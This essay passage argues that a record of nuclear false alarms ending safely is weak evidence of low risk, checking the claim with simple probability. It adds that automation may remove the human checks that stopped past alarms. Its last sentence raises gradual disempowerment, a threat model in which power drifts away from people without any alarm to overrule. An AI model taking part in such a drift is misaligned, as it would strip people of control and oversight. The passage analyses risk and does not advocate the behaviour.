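The long record of near misses that stopped short of disaster gives sceptics some support, but it is limited evidence of safety. If there had been 20 serious false alarms, each with a 14% chance of starting a war, all 20 would still have ended safely about one time in 20, so a clean record of that length can't rule out a fairly high risk per alarm. The people and procedures that stopped past alarms may also be absent from a system that companies or governments automate later. And the record has little bearing on gradual disempowerment, which might never produce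 an alarm for anyone to overrule.
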